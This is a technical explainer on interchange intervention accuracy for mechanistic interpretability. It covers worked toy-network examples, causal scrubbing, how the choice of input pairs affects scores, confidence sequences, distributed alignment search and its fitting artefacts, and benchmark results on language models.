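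Xia and Bareinboim keep the coarse variable and treat the missing detail as random, with probabilities that can depend on the variable's causes. In their example, one company sells the better of two cheap plans four times as often as the worse one, so a cheap plan from that company leads to a successful claim 74% of the time. A second company sells the opposite mix, and its rate is 26%. Such a model can give exactly the right probabilities even though it cannot predict individual cases. It would still score below 100%, because IIA counts individual matches. A score of 75% could therefore mean that the algorithm has a wrong step, or that its steps are right on average but its variables omit something the network uses.

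### What a 90% score supports for a new input

A higher score makes the algorithm a more reliable substitute for the network for only one kind of prediction. If a new base and source come from the same distribution as the test pairs, an algorithm that scores 90% has a 90% chance of predicting the network's output after the swap, apart from sampling error.

The score also limits how many inputs the algorithm can describe badly. If 10% of all swaps fail, at most 20% of base inputs can have half or more of their swaps fail, since otherwise the total would exceed 10%. But the score doesn't show which inputs those are.

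A score below 100% is much weaker evidence of what the network will do on a new input without a swap. The swap changes nothing when the base and source are the same, and such pairs make up one in ten of all pairs when there are ten inputs, but only one in a thousand when there are a thousand. With a thousand inputs, a network could therefore disagree with the algorithm on every ordinary input and still score 99.9%. The AND network shows the reverse pattern, since it matches the algorithm on every ordinary input but scores 81.25%. Researchers therefore need to measure ordinary accuracy separately.

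Explaining a particular output is harder still. On the input (False, True), the AND network outputs False. According to the algorithm, this is because the first input was False, and the output would have been True if $V_1$ had been True. Two sources can supply a True value for $V_1$, but they give outputs of 0.00 and −0.05, which both count as False. The explanation is therefore wrong for this input, even though more than four in five swaps match overall.

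Errors also accumulate when an argument relies on several predictions. Five predictions that are each 90% reliable are all correct 59% of the time if their errors are independent. If the errors are not independent, the figure can be anything from 50% to 90%.

An algorithm with a higher score is a better guide to how the network responds to random swaps, provided the algorithms are compared on the same inputs and scored the same way. For a single input, though, an algorithm that scores 90% with scattered failures may be a better guide than one that scores 95% but fails every time on that input.

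### Comparison with causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also replaces activations with their values on other inputs, but it never intervenes on the algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces the inputs to every part of the network. The replacement comes from a random input if the connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, and otherwise from an input that gives the algorithm's variable the same value as the base input does. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not affect the output. The score is the proportion of the network's performance that remains.

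For the AND network, the hypothesis is that only $x_1$ matters to $h_1$ and only $x_2$ matters to $h_2$. On the base (True, True), $h_1$ can be 0.50 or 0.45 and $h_2$ can be 0.55 or 0.50. Only one of the four combinations exceeds the threshold, so the output stays True a quarter of the time. The other three bases always correctly give False. The average over the four bases is 81.25%, the same as IIA. The scores agree here because both methods combine every possible $h_1$ with every possible $h_2$ equally often and score each combination against the same expected answer.

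The two metrics give different scores after a small change to the algorithm. Suppose $V_1$ and $V_2$ each store both inputs, and the output rule uses the first input from $V_1$ and the second from $V_2$. Causal scrubbing now requires a source that agrees with the base on both inputs. Only the base itself does, so nothing changes in the network and the score is 100%. IIA uses the same swaps as before, so it stays at 81.25%. A hypothesis that every detail is relevant always passes causal scrubbing, because it allows no replacements that could reveal a mistake.

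In other cases causal scrubbing is stricter, because it gives each path through the network its own copy of the parts along that path. If one part affects the output both directly and through a second part, causal scrubbing can use one source for the direct path and another for the indirect one. An ordinary swap gives the part the same value on both paths, so it can miss an error that appears only when the sources differ. With the extra copies, the computation needed for one scrubbed output can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, compared with linearly for one swap.

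Causal scrubbing compares the network's average performance before and after the replacements, so an input on which the network improves can cancel out one on which it gets worse. IIA counts each failure separately. But IIA needs the algorithm to predict an output for every swap. Causal scrubbing compares the network only with itself, so the algorithm doesn't have to produce the same kind of output as the network. For example, a researcher can test a hypothesis about what affects a language model's loss without writing an algorithm that predicts the loss.

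## How the choice of input pairs changes the score

IIA is an average over swaps, so it depends on which bases and sources a researcher pairs up. For the same network, algorithm and alignment, the score can be 0% on one set of pairs and 100% on another. The AND network is small enough to show this exactly.

### Swaps that should change the output

If the base input to the AND algorithm is (False, False), replacing $V_1$ with its value from the source leaves the second input False, so the algorithm outputs False whatever the source is. A network can therefore pass this test without storing the first input anywhere.

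The test is harder when the base and source form an output-changing pair, meaning that the swap changes the algorithm's output on the base. For $V_1$, the base's second input must be True and the source's first input must differ from the base's. Four of the 16 ordered pairs are output-changing for $V_1$, and four are for $V_2$. The table separates the 32 swaps by whether the pair is output-changing and adds three trivial systems for comparison. These counts were calculated for this report from the published weights, because Geiger and colleagues give only the network's overall score.

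| System | All 32 swaps | 8 output-changing | Other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND network | 26 | 4 | 22 |
| AND network after one step of interchange intervention training | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Ignores every swap | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Always outputs False | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Outputs the right answer for the source | 24 | 6 | 18 |

The original network scores 81.25%, only 6.25 percentage points more than each of the three trivial systems. On the output-changing pairs it gets half right, which is no better than always answering False and worse than repeating the source's answer. The trivial systems correspond to real mistakes in choosing an alignment. If the swapped part has no effect on the output, the network behaves like the system that ignores swaps. If the part already holds the final answer, the network behaves like the system that repeats the source's answer.

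The network's 4 correct answers out of 8 are all on swaps that should turn True into False. It gets all four swaps that should turn False into True wrong. A researcher who tested only one direction would report 100% or 0%.

The other 24 swaps are still worth running. The network fails two of them, both of which have (True, True) as the base and replace one activation that counts as True with another. Output-changing pairs cannot test this kind of replacement directly, because they always replace True with False or the reverse.

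If a share $c$ of the pairs is output-changing, the overall score is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = c \cdot \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{changing}} + (1-c) \cdot \mathrm{IIA}_{\text{other}}$$

and a system that ignores every swap scores $1-c$. This baseline varies a great deal between tasks. In the algorithm that adds three numbers by first adding two of them, suppose each number is a random digit from 0 to 9. The base and source then have the same intermediate sum only 6.7% of the time, so ignoring the swap scores 6.7%. An IIA of 75% would be substantial evidence for that algorithm, but it is no evidence at all for the AND algorithm.

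Some researchers avoid the problem by building their tests entirely from output-changing pairs. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. In one of their examples, the base is (12, 61) and the source is (99, 61). The model normally answers 61 on the base, but after a swap at the first number's position it answered 12. The researchers conclude that the model works out which position holds the larger number and then gives the number at that position. Under that algorithm, 12 is the right answer, because the larger number in the source comes first and the first number in the base is 12. The design rules out two trivial explanations, since ignoring the swap would give 61 and copying the source's answer would give 99.

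The choice of pairs still limits what the score covers. The numbers in each prompt always had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, so no swap tested a close comparison such as 52 with 57. The score also depended only on the first digit of the answer. After one swap of a whole layer, the model answered 30 where the algorithm's answer was 33, and this counted as a match. Hindupur and colleagues also scored the smaller parts of the network that their argument depends on using the whole number, and found similar scores.

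### Pairs that separate two hypotheses

Two different algorithms can predict the same change in output. For example, a network that computes "($a$ and $b$) or $c$" might first compute "$a$ and $b$" and then combine the result with $c$. It might instead first compute "$a$ or $c$" and then output True if both this result and "$b$ or $c$" are True. The two procedures give the same answer on all eight inputs.

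Suppose the base input is (False, True, False) and the source input is (True, True, False), in the order $a$, $b$, $c$. On the source, both "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ or $c$" are True. Putting either value into the base changes the output from False to True, so this pair cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. If the source is instead (True, False, False), "$a$ and $b$" is False and "$a$ or $c$" is True, so the first hypothesis predicts an output of False and the second predicts True.

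The hypotheses predict different outputs for 20 of the 64 ordered pairs. If the network holds "$a$ and $b$" in the swapped part, the wrong hypothesis still scores 44 out of 64, or 69%. It would score 100% on a test set made only of pairs for which the two predictions match.

Testing only output-changing pairs doesn't fully solve this, because the two hypotheses predict changes for different pairs. Under "$a$ and $b$", 12 pairs should change the output, but only 8 of the 20 pairs that separate the hypotheses are among them. The 12 exclude the pair with source (True, False, False), because "$a$ and $b$" predicts no change there. When the output is True or False and both algorithms are correct on ordinary inputs, their predictions after a swap can differ only if one predicts a change and the other doesn't. A researcher comparing them therefore needs to test the pairs for which either one predicts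 a change.

Random sampling eventually finds such pairs, but it needs more swaps when they are rarer. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* measured this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The program gives each item in a sequence its rank, the number of smaller items. The researchers compared the correct algorithm with one that has a single error: when the first item is the smallest, it gets the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a random sequence of $\ell$ different items, the first is the smallest with probability $1/\ell$.

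They compiled programs for sequences of 2 to 15 items and counted how many interventions it took to detect the error 95% of the time. The number grew roughly in proportion to $\ell$. They used their own error measures instead of IIA, but the reason applies to any score based on random samples. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent interventions exposes the error is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)^n.$$

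For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once with 15 items, $n$ must be at least 44. The paper's estimate of about $2.5\ell$ gives 38, while the formula approaches $3\ell$ for long sequences. An error that appears in one swap in a thousand takes 2,995 swaps for the same chance. Seeing the error once is enough to reject exact abstraction but has little effect on an average. If the faulty algorithm failed only when the first item was the smallest, it would still match 93% of the time with 15 items.

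Someone who already suspects this error can test for it with one sequence that starts with its smallest item, instead of 44 random sequences. Random pairs are useful for estimating an average and for catching errors nobody has thought of, but testing a known rival hypothesis is more efficient with pairs chosen to separate it from the main one.

### How much each swap replaces

Researchers also choose how much to swap at once. Asiaee varied this for the simplified digit-recognition networks described earlier, which keep 256 of the 512 activations in one layer and serve as the algorithm. Each test draws two images and swaps each of the 256 activations independently with probability $p$. A test therefore swaps about 26 activations on average when $p$ is 0.1, and 128 when $p$ is 0.5.

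| How the smaller network was made | IIA at $p = 0.1$ | IIA at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Merging activations with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing the activations that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Removing activations at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The networks are the same in both columns. In the first row, the score falls by more than 42 points because the swaps are larger. The gap between the first two methods also grows, from 0.6 points under small swaps, which is too close to tell which is better, to 13 points under large ones, which is well outside the margin of error.

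Either column can mislead. At $p = 0.5$, half the layer's values come from one image and half from another. This mixture is probably unlike anything the network produces on its own, so a low score may be weak evidence of how the network behaves in ordinary use. Replacing 26 activations may often leave the predicted digit unchanged, and in those cases a system that ignored the swap would also score well. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong swaps.

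### Keeping an interval valid while watching the score

Once a researcher has fixed the inputs and the swaps, the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. The earlier figure of 738 swaps for a margin of 5 percentage points does not hold if the researcher can stop when the score looks good. Asiaee addresses this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever the researcher stops.

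A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each swap, that all contain the true score at the same time with a stated probability, such as 95%. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all the possible stopping points:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

Here $b_n$ is the margin after $n$ swaps. The shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most $\delta$, however often the researcher checks the results. With $\delta$ at 5%, the margin after 738 swaps is 10.9 points instead of 5, and it takes 4,172 swaps to bring it down to 5.

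Asiaee's more efficient intervals, which account for how much the results vary, work like a series of bets. For each candidate failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that rate on each swap. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore reject any rate for which the gambler reaches 20.

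Suppose the candidate failure rate is 10% and every swap succeeds. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, and 62 successes bring it to 20. In Asiaee's test of a network against an unmodified copy of itself, where no swap can fail, the betting method took 64 swaps to establish a score of at least 90%, while the simple method took 889. For a score of at least 95%, they took 125 and 4,172 swaps, respectively.

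A researcher may also want to test more of the swaps that are likely to fail, but this changes the average score unless the results are reweighted. In the AND network, a quarter of swaps are output-changing. If a researcher drew them half the time and took a plain average, the expected score would be 70.8% instead of the correct 81.25%. Giving each output-changing swap a weight of 0.5 and every other swap a weight of 1.5 corrects this.

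Such targeting took more swaps than random sampling in Asiaee's tests. To show that a poor match was below 70%, random sampling needed a median of 88 swaps over five runs, while a method that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To show that a good match was at least 90%, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 swaps and the other method needed 3,800. Whatever the sampling method, a narrow interval applies only to the population of inputs and swaps that the researcher chose.

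### Redundant parts of a network

The choice of pairs can also hide parts of the network that matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one throw is removed, so anyone who removes one throw at a time will conclude that neither throw broke it.

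Suppose a network stores two copies of a yes-or-no input and outputs True if either copy is True. A researcher hypothesizes that the first copy alone determines the output, and swaps only that copy. With a True base and a False source, the second copy keeps the output True instead of the predicted False, so the first copy seems to have no effect. With a False base and a True source, the output changes to True as predicted, so the first copy seems to determine the output alone. Both conclusions are wrong, and the researcher needs to test both kinds of pair to discover this.

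Mueller therefore advises researchers to remove a signal where it is present and also to inject it where it is absent. They should also vary the inputs. In one of Mueller's examples, one part of a network detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help the network predict country names. If most of the test sentences contain both kinds of term, each part can make up for the loss of the other. Sentences with only one kind would show what each part does.

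Better input pairs cannot reveal the role of every part of a network. In some language models, a backup part becomes active only when the main part stops working, so swapping the backup alone has no effect. A researcher has to disable the main part first or swap both together. Testing every combination of parts is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests a step-by-step search as a compromise.

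Researchers know less about how often redundancy causes parts to be missed in practice. As of 2024, according to Mueller, they had found backup parts in large language models but had not shown a group of parts in such a model that were all active at once and interchangeable. More often, the parts' effects add up, so each part makes a measurable difference. Graded measures can detect that difference, but IIA may still miss it because it counts a contribution only if it changes the answer.

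Mueller also warns about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In an algorithm with "boulder" as a variable, swapping that variable alone never changes the final outcome, because the hiker ducks whenever there is a boulder. The variable therefore has no output-changing pairs, and a network whose output was unaffected by the swaps would score 100% on it. To test such a variable, a researcher has to look at its effect on the next step, or hold the next step fixed while swapping it.

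### Excluding wrong answers and fixing the pairs in advance

Researchers often discard inputs that the network gets wrong. For comparisons of three numbers, Hindupur and colleagues drew 1,400 examples and kept the 1,341 for which the model answered both the base and the source correctly in every ordering they tested. They didn't need to filter the two-digit pairs because the model answered all of them correctly.

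If the network gives a wrong answer before any swap, a failed swap on that input is weak evidence about whether the researcher has found the right part. This is a good reason to exclude such inputs, but doing so also removes the cases where the algorithm is already known to mispredict the network's output. A second algorithm that reproduced the network's mistakes would describe the network better, yet without swaps, the two algorithms would give the same outputs on the remaining inputs.

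The effect of removing pairs on the score depends on how many are removed. Removing 59 of 1,400 examples can't change a score by more than 4.2 points. But if a network is right 75% of the time, requiring it to be correct on both the base and the source keeps only about 56% of randomly drawn pairs. An IIA of 95% on those pairs could mean anything from 53% to 97% on all of them.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for locating an algorithm's variables in language models. It includes a model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark fixes in advance which other inputs are paired with each test input, so a difference between two methods cannot come from one being tested on easier pairs. Part of the test data is private, which makes it harder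 to tune a method to the test. For one task, the private data includes names that do not appear in the public data.

The drawback of a shared list is that if no pair on it distinguishes two hypotheses, they will tie however many teams run the test. Some of the lists are also short. The benchmark's simplest multiple-choice task has 50 public test questions, compared with 1,000 for addition. If each question supplied one independent swap, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be 19 points for the multiple-choice task and 4.3 for addition, using the same formula that requires 738 swaps for a 5-point margin.

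Research on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task, gives a reason to vary the pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of individual connections in the small language model GPT-2. A connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. They also ran standard methods for finding circuits on resampled versions of the same data. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits found this way shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. In GPT-2, the circuits also changed when the researchers varied the amount of random noise they added to the inputs. These experiments don't measure IIA directly, and part of the instability comes from approximations in the search methods. But Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the inputs and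 varying the counterfactual, and both are easy to do with swaps.

### What a report of IIA must state about its pairs

Asiaee's checklist for reporting such scores asks for the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions, and an interval instead of a single number. For IIA, a reader needs the following details:

- where the inputs came from, what rule excluded any of them, and what share of pairs this removed
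- whether the test used every pair, a random sample or a fixed list, and how many sources each base had
- which variables each swap changed, and how much of the network it replaced
- how many pairs were output-changing, with separate scores for these and for the rest, and for each direction of change if there are only a few possible outputs
- what a system that ignores the swap, one that always gives the commonest answer and one that repeats the source's answer would score on the same pairs
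- which rival algorithms the researcher considered, and on how many of the pairs they predict something different
- how many independent swaps the score rests on, and whether anyone checked the results before deciding when to stop or which swaps to try next

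## Learning which part of the network to swap

The AND network's score of 81.25% depends on an alignment chosen by hand, in which each hidden activation stands for one variable. Networks often don't store variables that way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the alignment instead. It rotates a layer's activations so that swapping a few of the new coordinates has the same effect as swapping a variable in the algorithm. This often gives much higher scores, but part of the increase can come from the fitting itself.

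### Why single activations are often the wrong unit

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with a variant of the AND network. Its hidden layer contains the two inputs turned through 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs True if the result is above zero. Its output is correct for all four inputs. Suppose $h_1$ stands for $V_1$, the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, True). After the swap, the algorithm outputs True, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs False. Two of the 32 swaps fail, so IIA is 93.75%.

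Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If a researcher swaps one of these coordinates and then undoes the rotation, the network receives activations that some real input would produce. All 32 swaps then succeed, even though the network is the same and only the axes used to describe it have changed.

A rotation is not enough for the original AND network. There, $x_1$ pushes the hidden layer in the direction (0.45, 0.05) and $x_2$ pushes it in the direction (0.05, 0.5). These directions are not at right angles, and a rotation can't change the angle between them. The best rotation gets 28 of the 32 swaps right, or 87.5%. A general linear map can also stretch and shear the layer:

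$$y_1 = \frac{0.5h_1 - 0.05h_2}{0.2225}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{0.45h_2 - 0.05h_1}{0.2225}$$

These coordinates equal $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the score is 100%. The same network with the same weights therefore scores 81.25%, 87.5% or 100%, depending on which maps the researcher allows.

### DAS step by step

DAS restricts the map to rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections). For a layer with activations $h_b$ on the base and $h_s$ on the source, the swap is

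$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a matrix that keeps $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The first term keeps the base's values for the other coordinates, and the second supplies the source's values for the chosen ones. Swapping whole activations is the special case where $R = I$.

The procedure is as follows:

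1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of coordinates $k$. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
3. Replace $k$ of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation on the base.
5. Compare the network's output with the counterfactual output from the algorithm, and compute a loss.
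6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat with new pairs.
7. Freeze $R$ and compute IIA on pairs held out from training.

DAS uses the same loss as interchange intervention training, but it trains only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets a separate block of rotated coordinates, even when every variable draws on every activation.

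The researcher still has to pick the layer and $k$, usually by trying several of each. Gradient descent can also get stuck on a poor rotation, so researchers often run it from several random starting points and report the best result.

### Hierarchical equality

In the first full test, a network had to compare two pairs of objects and decide whether the two comparisons agreed. Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a random vector and trained a network with three hidden layers until it answered perfectly, even for vectors it had never seen. They then fitted rotations for three algorithms that all solve the task. The table gives IIA for a network with 16 activations per layer and a swap size of 8.

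| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. For the first algorithm, a search over groups of neighbouring activations reached only 60%, and the closest whole-activation match to the learned rotation reached 73%. So the network compares each pair separately but spreads the results over many activations in its first layer.

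These scores come from the training pairs and from the best of three runs, which favours DAS. The bias is probably small, because a rotation of 16 activations has only 120 free angles and the researchers trained it on 640,000 examples.

They also tested whether a learned subspace that seemed to hold "the first pair is equal" actually held the two objects, leaving later layers to compare them. They fitted a second rotation inside the subspace and tried to swap only the identity of the first object. The score was 51%, so the subspace apparently held the comparison itself.

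The same check gave a different result for BERT on the sentence-entailment task. A block in layer 9 scored 100% as a representation of the relation between the two words that differ, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". But a rotation within this block made it possible to swap the identity of a single word, with up to 98% success. The network was storing the two words separately, which is compatible with a perfect score for the relation.

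### The Alpaca study

DAS becomes expensive in a large model, where $k$ could be anything from one to several thousand. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each block along with the rotation. Each block $j$ has a lower boundary $b_j$ and an upper boundary $b_{j+1}$, and coordinate $i$ comes from the source in proportion to

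$$m_{j,i} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At first the boundaries are blurred, so gradient descent can move them. As training reduces $\beta$ towards zero, each coordinate ends up either inside the block or outside it.

The researchers applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms:

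| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | 60% |

The first two algorithms score far above their baselines, and the other two only slightly above. The first can score higher than the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model from a state that leads to a mistake into one that doesn't. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the layer's 4,096 coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400.

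The learned alignments also carried over to new prompts. A rotation fitted on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. When the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the highest score was still 83%. These transfer results are better evidence than the original scores, because the researchers did not refit the rotation.

### Results on current benchmarks

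Alpaca is an old model, and researchers now compare alignment methods on shared tasks such as those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores the methods by IIA. Arad and colleagues report the results below for Llama-3.1-8B in the benchmark's 2025 shared task. The first figure in each cell is the average over layers and test sets, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer.

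| Variable | Swapping the whole layer | DAS | DAS variant with an added tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The continent a city is on | 53% (62%) | 75% (83%) | 84% (89%) |
| The country a city is in | 47% (53%) | 58% (64%) | 70% (79%) |
| The language of a city | 47% (57%) | 63% (70%) | 72% (79%) |
| The carry in two-digit addition | 35% (45%) | 54% (65%) | 53% (65%) |

DAS did better than swapping the whole layer because the layer also contains facts that should stay the same, such as a city's language when the swap is meant to change only its continent. In a simple multiple-choice task, by contrast, swapping the whole layer moved the final answer correctly 100% of the time at the best layer, so a learned rotation could not improve that score. The rotation did help with the position of the correct option, raising the best score from 68% to 91%.

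The last column comes from the only team that entered this track. Its method passes the rotated activations through tanh, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. This raised the scores for facts about cities but not for the carry. The organisers ask for more controls on such methods, since sufficiently flexible non-linear maps may find variables that the network doesn't contain.

*PLOT*, from May 2026, is meant to reduce the computation needed to try DAS at every layer. It first records how swapping each variable changes the algorithm's output, and how swapping each candidate part changes the network's output. It then matches variables to parts with similar effects using optimal transport, which pairs two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The researcher can swap the matched parts directly or run DAS only in the layers this matching identifies.

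| Task | *PLOT* alone | *PLOT*, then DAS | DAS everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not tested | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| Adding two 4-bit numbers | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice in Gemma-2-2B | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

*PLOT* achieved its hierarchical equality result without rotation, despite the earlier finding that whole activations work badly. It could combine activations from anywhere in the network and adjust how far each one moved towards its value on the source. The older search was limited to neighbouring activations within one layer and always replaced them completely.

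The multiple-choice results also show that DAS can miss a good linear subspace. For the answer itself, DAS scored 87.0%, while a method that selects from the directions in which the activations vary most scored 94.4%. DAS could have chosen the same subspace, because a rotation can express it. A low DAS score may therefore mean only that the search failed to find a good subspace.

### A null result for carries

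*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in column addition. It compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in post-training and one from the end. Probes could partly decode the carry from both versions. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

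For the swaps, Dalton paired four-digit problems that had opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training and another 256 to choose among four layers, two positions in the text and three random starts. On 64 held-out pairs, the early version gave the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) and the final version for eight (12.5%).

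Those figures are not directly comparable with Alpaca's because every swap should have changed the output and the whole answer had to be right. A model unaffected by the swaps would therefore score 0% instead of about 50%. Even so, the swaps clearly failed. They also changed digits that should have stayed the same in 37.5% of cases for the early version and about 10% for the final one. The learned blocks took up just over half of the layer, compared with 5–10% in Alpaca, so the search had not isolated a compact variable.

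Dalton doesn't conclude that the model works without a carry. The model may spread the carry over several layers or words, or encode it non-linearly, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. The training set was also small for a rotation of 4,096 activations, which has about 8.4 million free angles. But a poorly fitted rotation can't be the only problem, because replacing the full activations of eight consecutive tokens at a later layer did no better and never produced the predicted answer.

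### How fitting can raise the score by itself

DAS searches for a subspace that makes the swaps succeed. If the search is flexible enough, it may find one even if the network wasn't using the variable. In the AND network, for example, if an invertible linear map takes the two inputs to the two hidden activations, another linear map can recover $x_1$ and $x_2$. Every such network that computes AND correctly will therefore score 100% if the researcher allows all linear maps, even if its hidden weights are random. The score then shows only that the layer keeps both inputs.

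Testing on held-out pairs can show that a rotation has only memorised its training pairs. If the rotation relies on an accidental but consistent feature of the network, it can still pass this test, because the feature is present in the held-out pairs too. Researchers use several baselines to address this problem.

The control that takes the least compute is a random rotation. At one location in Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 83% to 53%. This shows how much the balance of answers contributes to the score, but it can't show how much fitting contributes, because a random rotation hasn't been fitted to anything.

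Running DAS on a random network can show whether the search itself produces a high score. Geiger and colleagues tried it on untrained networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but IIA rose as they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16 input numbers, because a larger layer has more accidental structure for the search to choose from.

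In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues also fitted DAS to the first layer of an untrained model of the same size. Scores ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the position in the text, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. Every score fell to 0% on the new prompts that the trained model's alignments had passed, and again when the researchers moved the alignments to a second untrained model. In this case, the transfer tests separated learned structure from accidental structure much more clearly than the original score did.

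A control task keeps the trained network but replaces the outputs with arbitrary ones. Wu and colleagues found that DAS could make the untrained model favour "dog" and "give" just as it could "yes" and "no". CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks, uses control tasks to check what a method can achieve through fitting alone. If DAS does nearly as well on a control task as on the real one, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the network's algorithm.

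Comparing rival algorithms is another useful check, but it can be inconclusive when all score well. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how language models choose a pronoun for someone mentioned earlier. Suppose a text calls a technician "they" and then calls a customer "she". To refer to the technician again, a model might reuse the technician's own pronoun, repeat the latest pronoun, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. In Gemma-2-9B, Boundless DAS found a subspace for each of these three algorithms, with scores of 100%, 100% and 90%.

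The researchers concluded that the mechanisms coexist. To check that they were distinct, they tested each learned rotation on data designed for the others. Gemma's rotation for the latest pronoun scored 99% on the data that isolated this mechanism, and 12% and 0% on the other two sets. But across models, the scores of the rotations for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype tended to rise and fall together, so high scores for those two are weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

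### The dispute over dormant paths

A swap can also succeed by sending information along a path that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a learned direction combines two unrelated ones. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output if it changed but has the same value on every relevant input.

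For example, suppose a network receives a number $x$ and should output the same number. Its three hidden activations equal $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third activation carries the number to the output. The first is disconnected because its weight is 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the DAS formula for a single coordinate becomes

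$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0)$$

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the swap changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which is the source's number. The output matches the source for every pair, so IIA is 100%. But the third activation, which normally carries the number, stayed at 1. The swap instead used the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

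Swapping either of the first two activations alone would have no effect, because the disconnected one can't change the output and the dormant one has the same value on base and source. To check for this problem, a researcher can split a learned direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and swap each separately.

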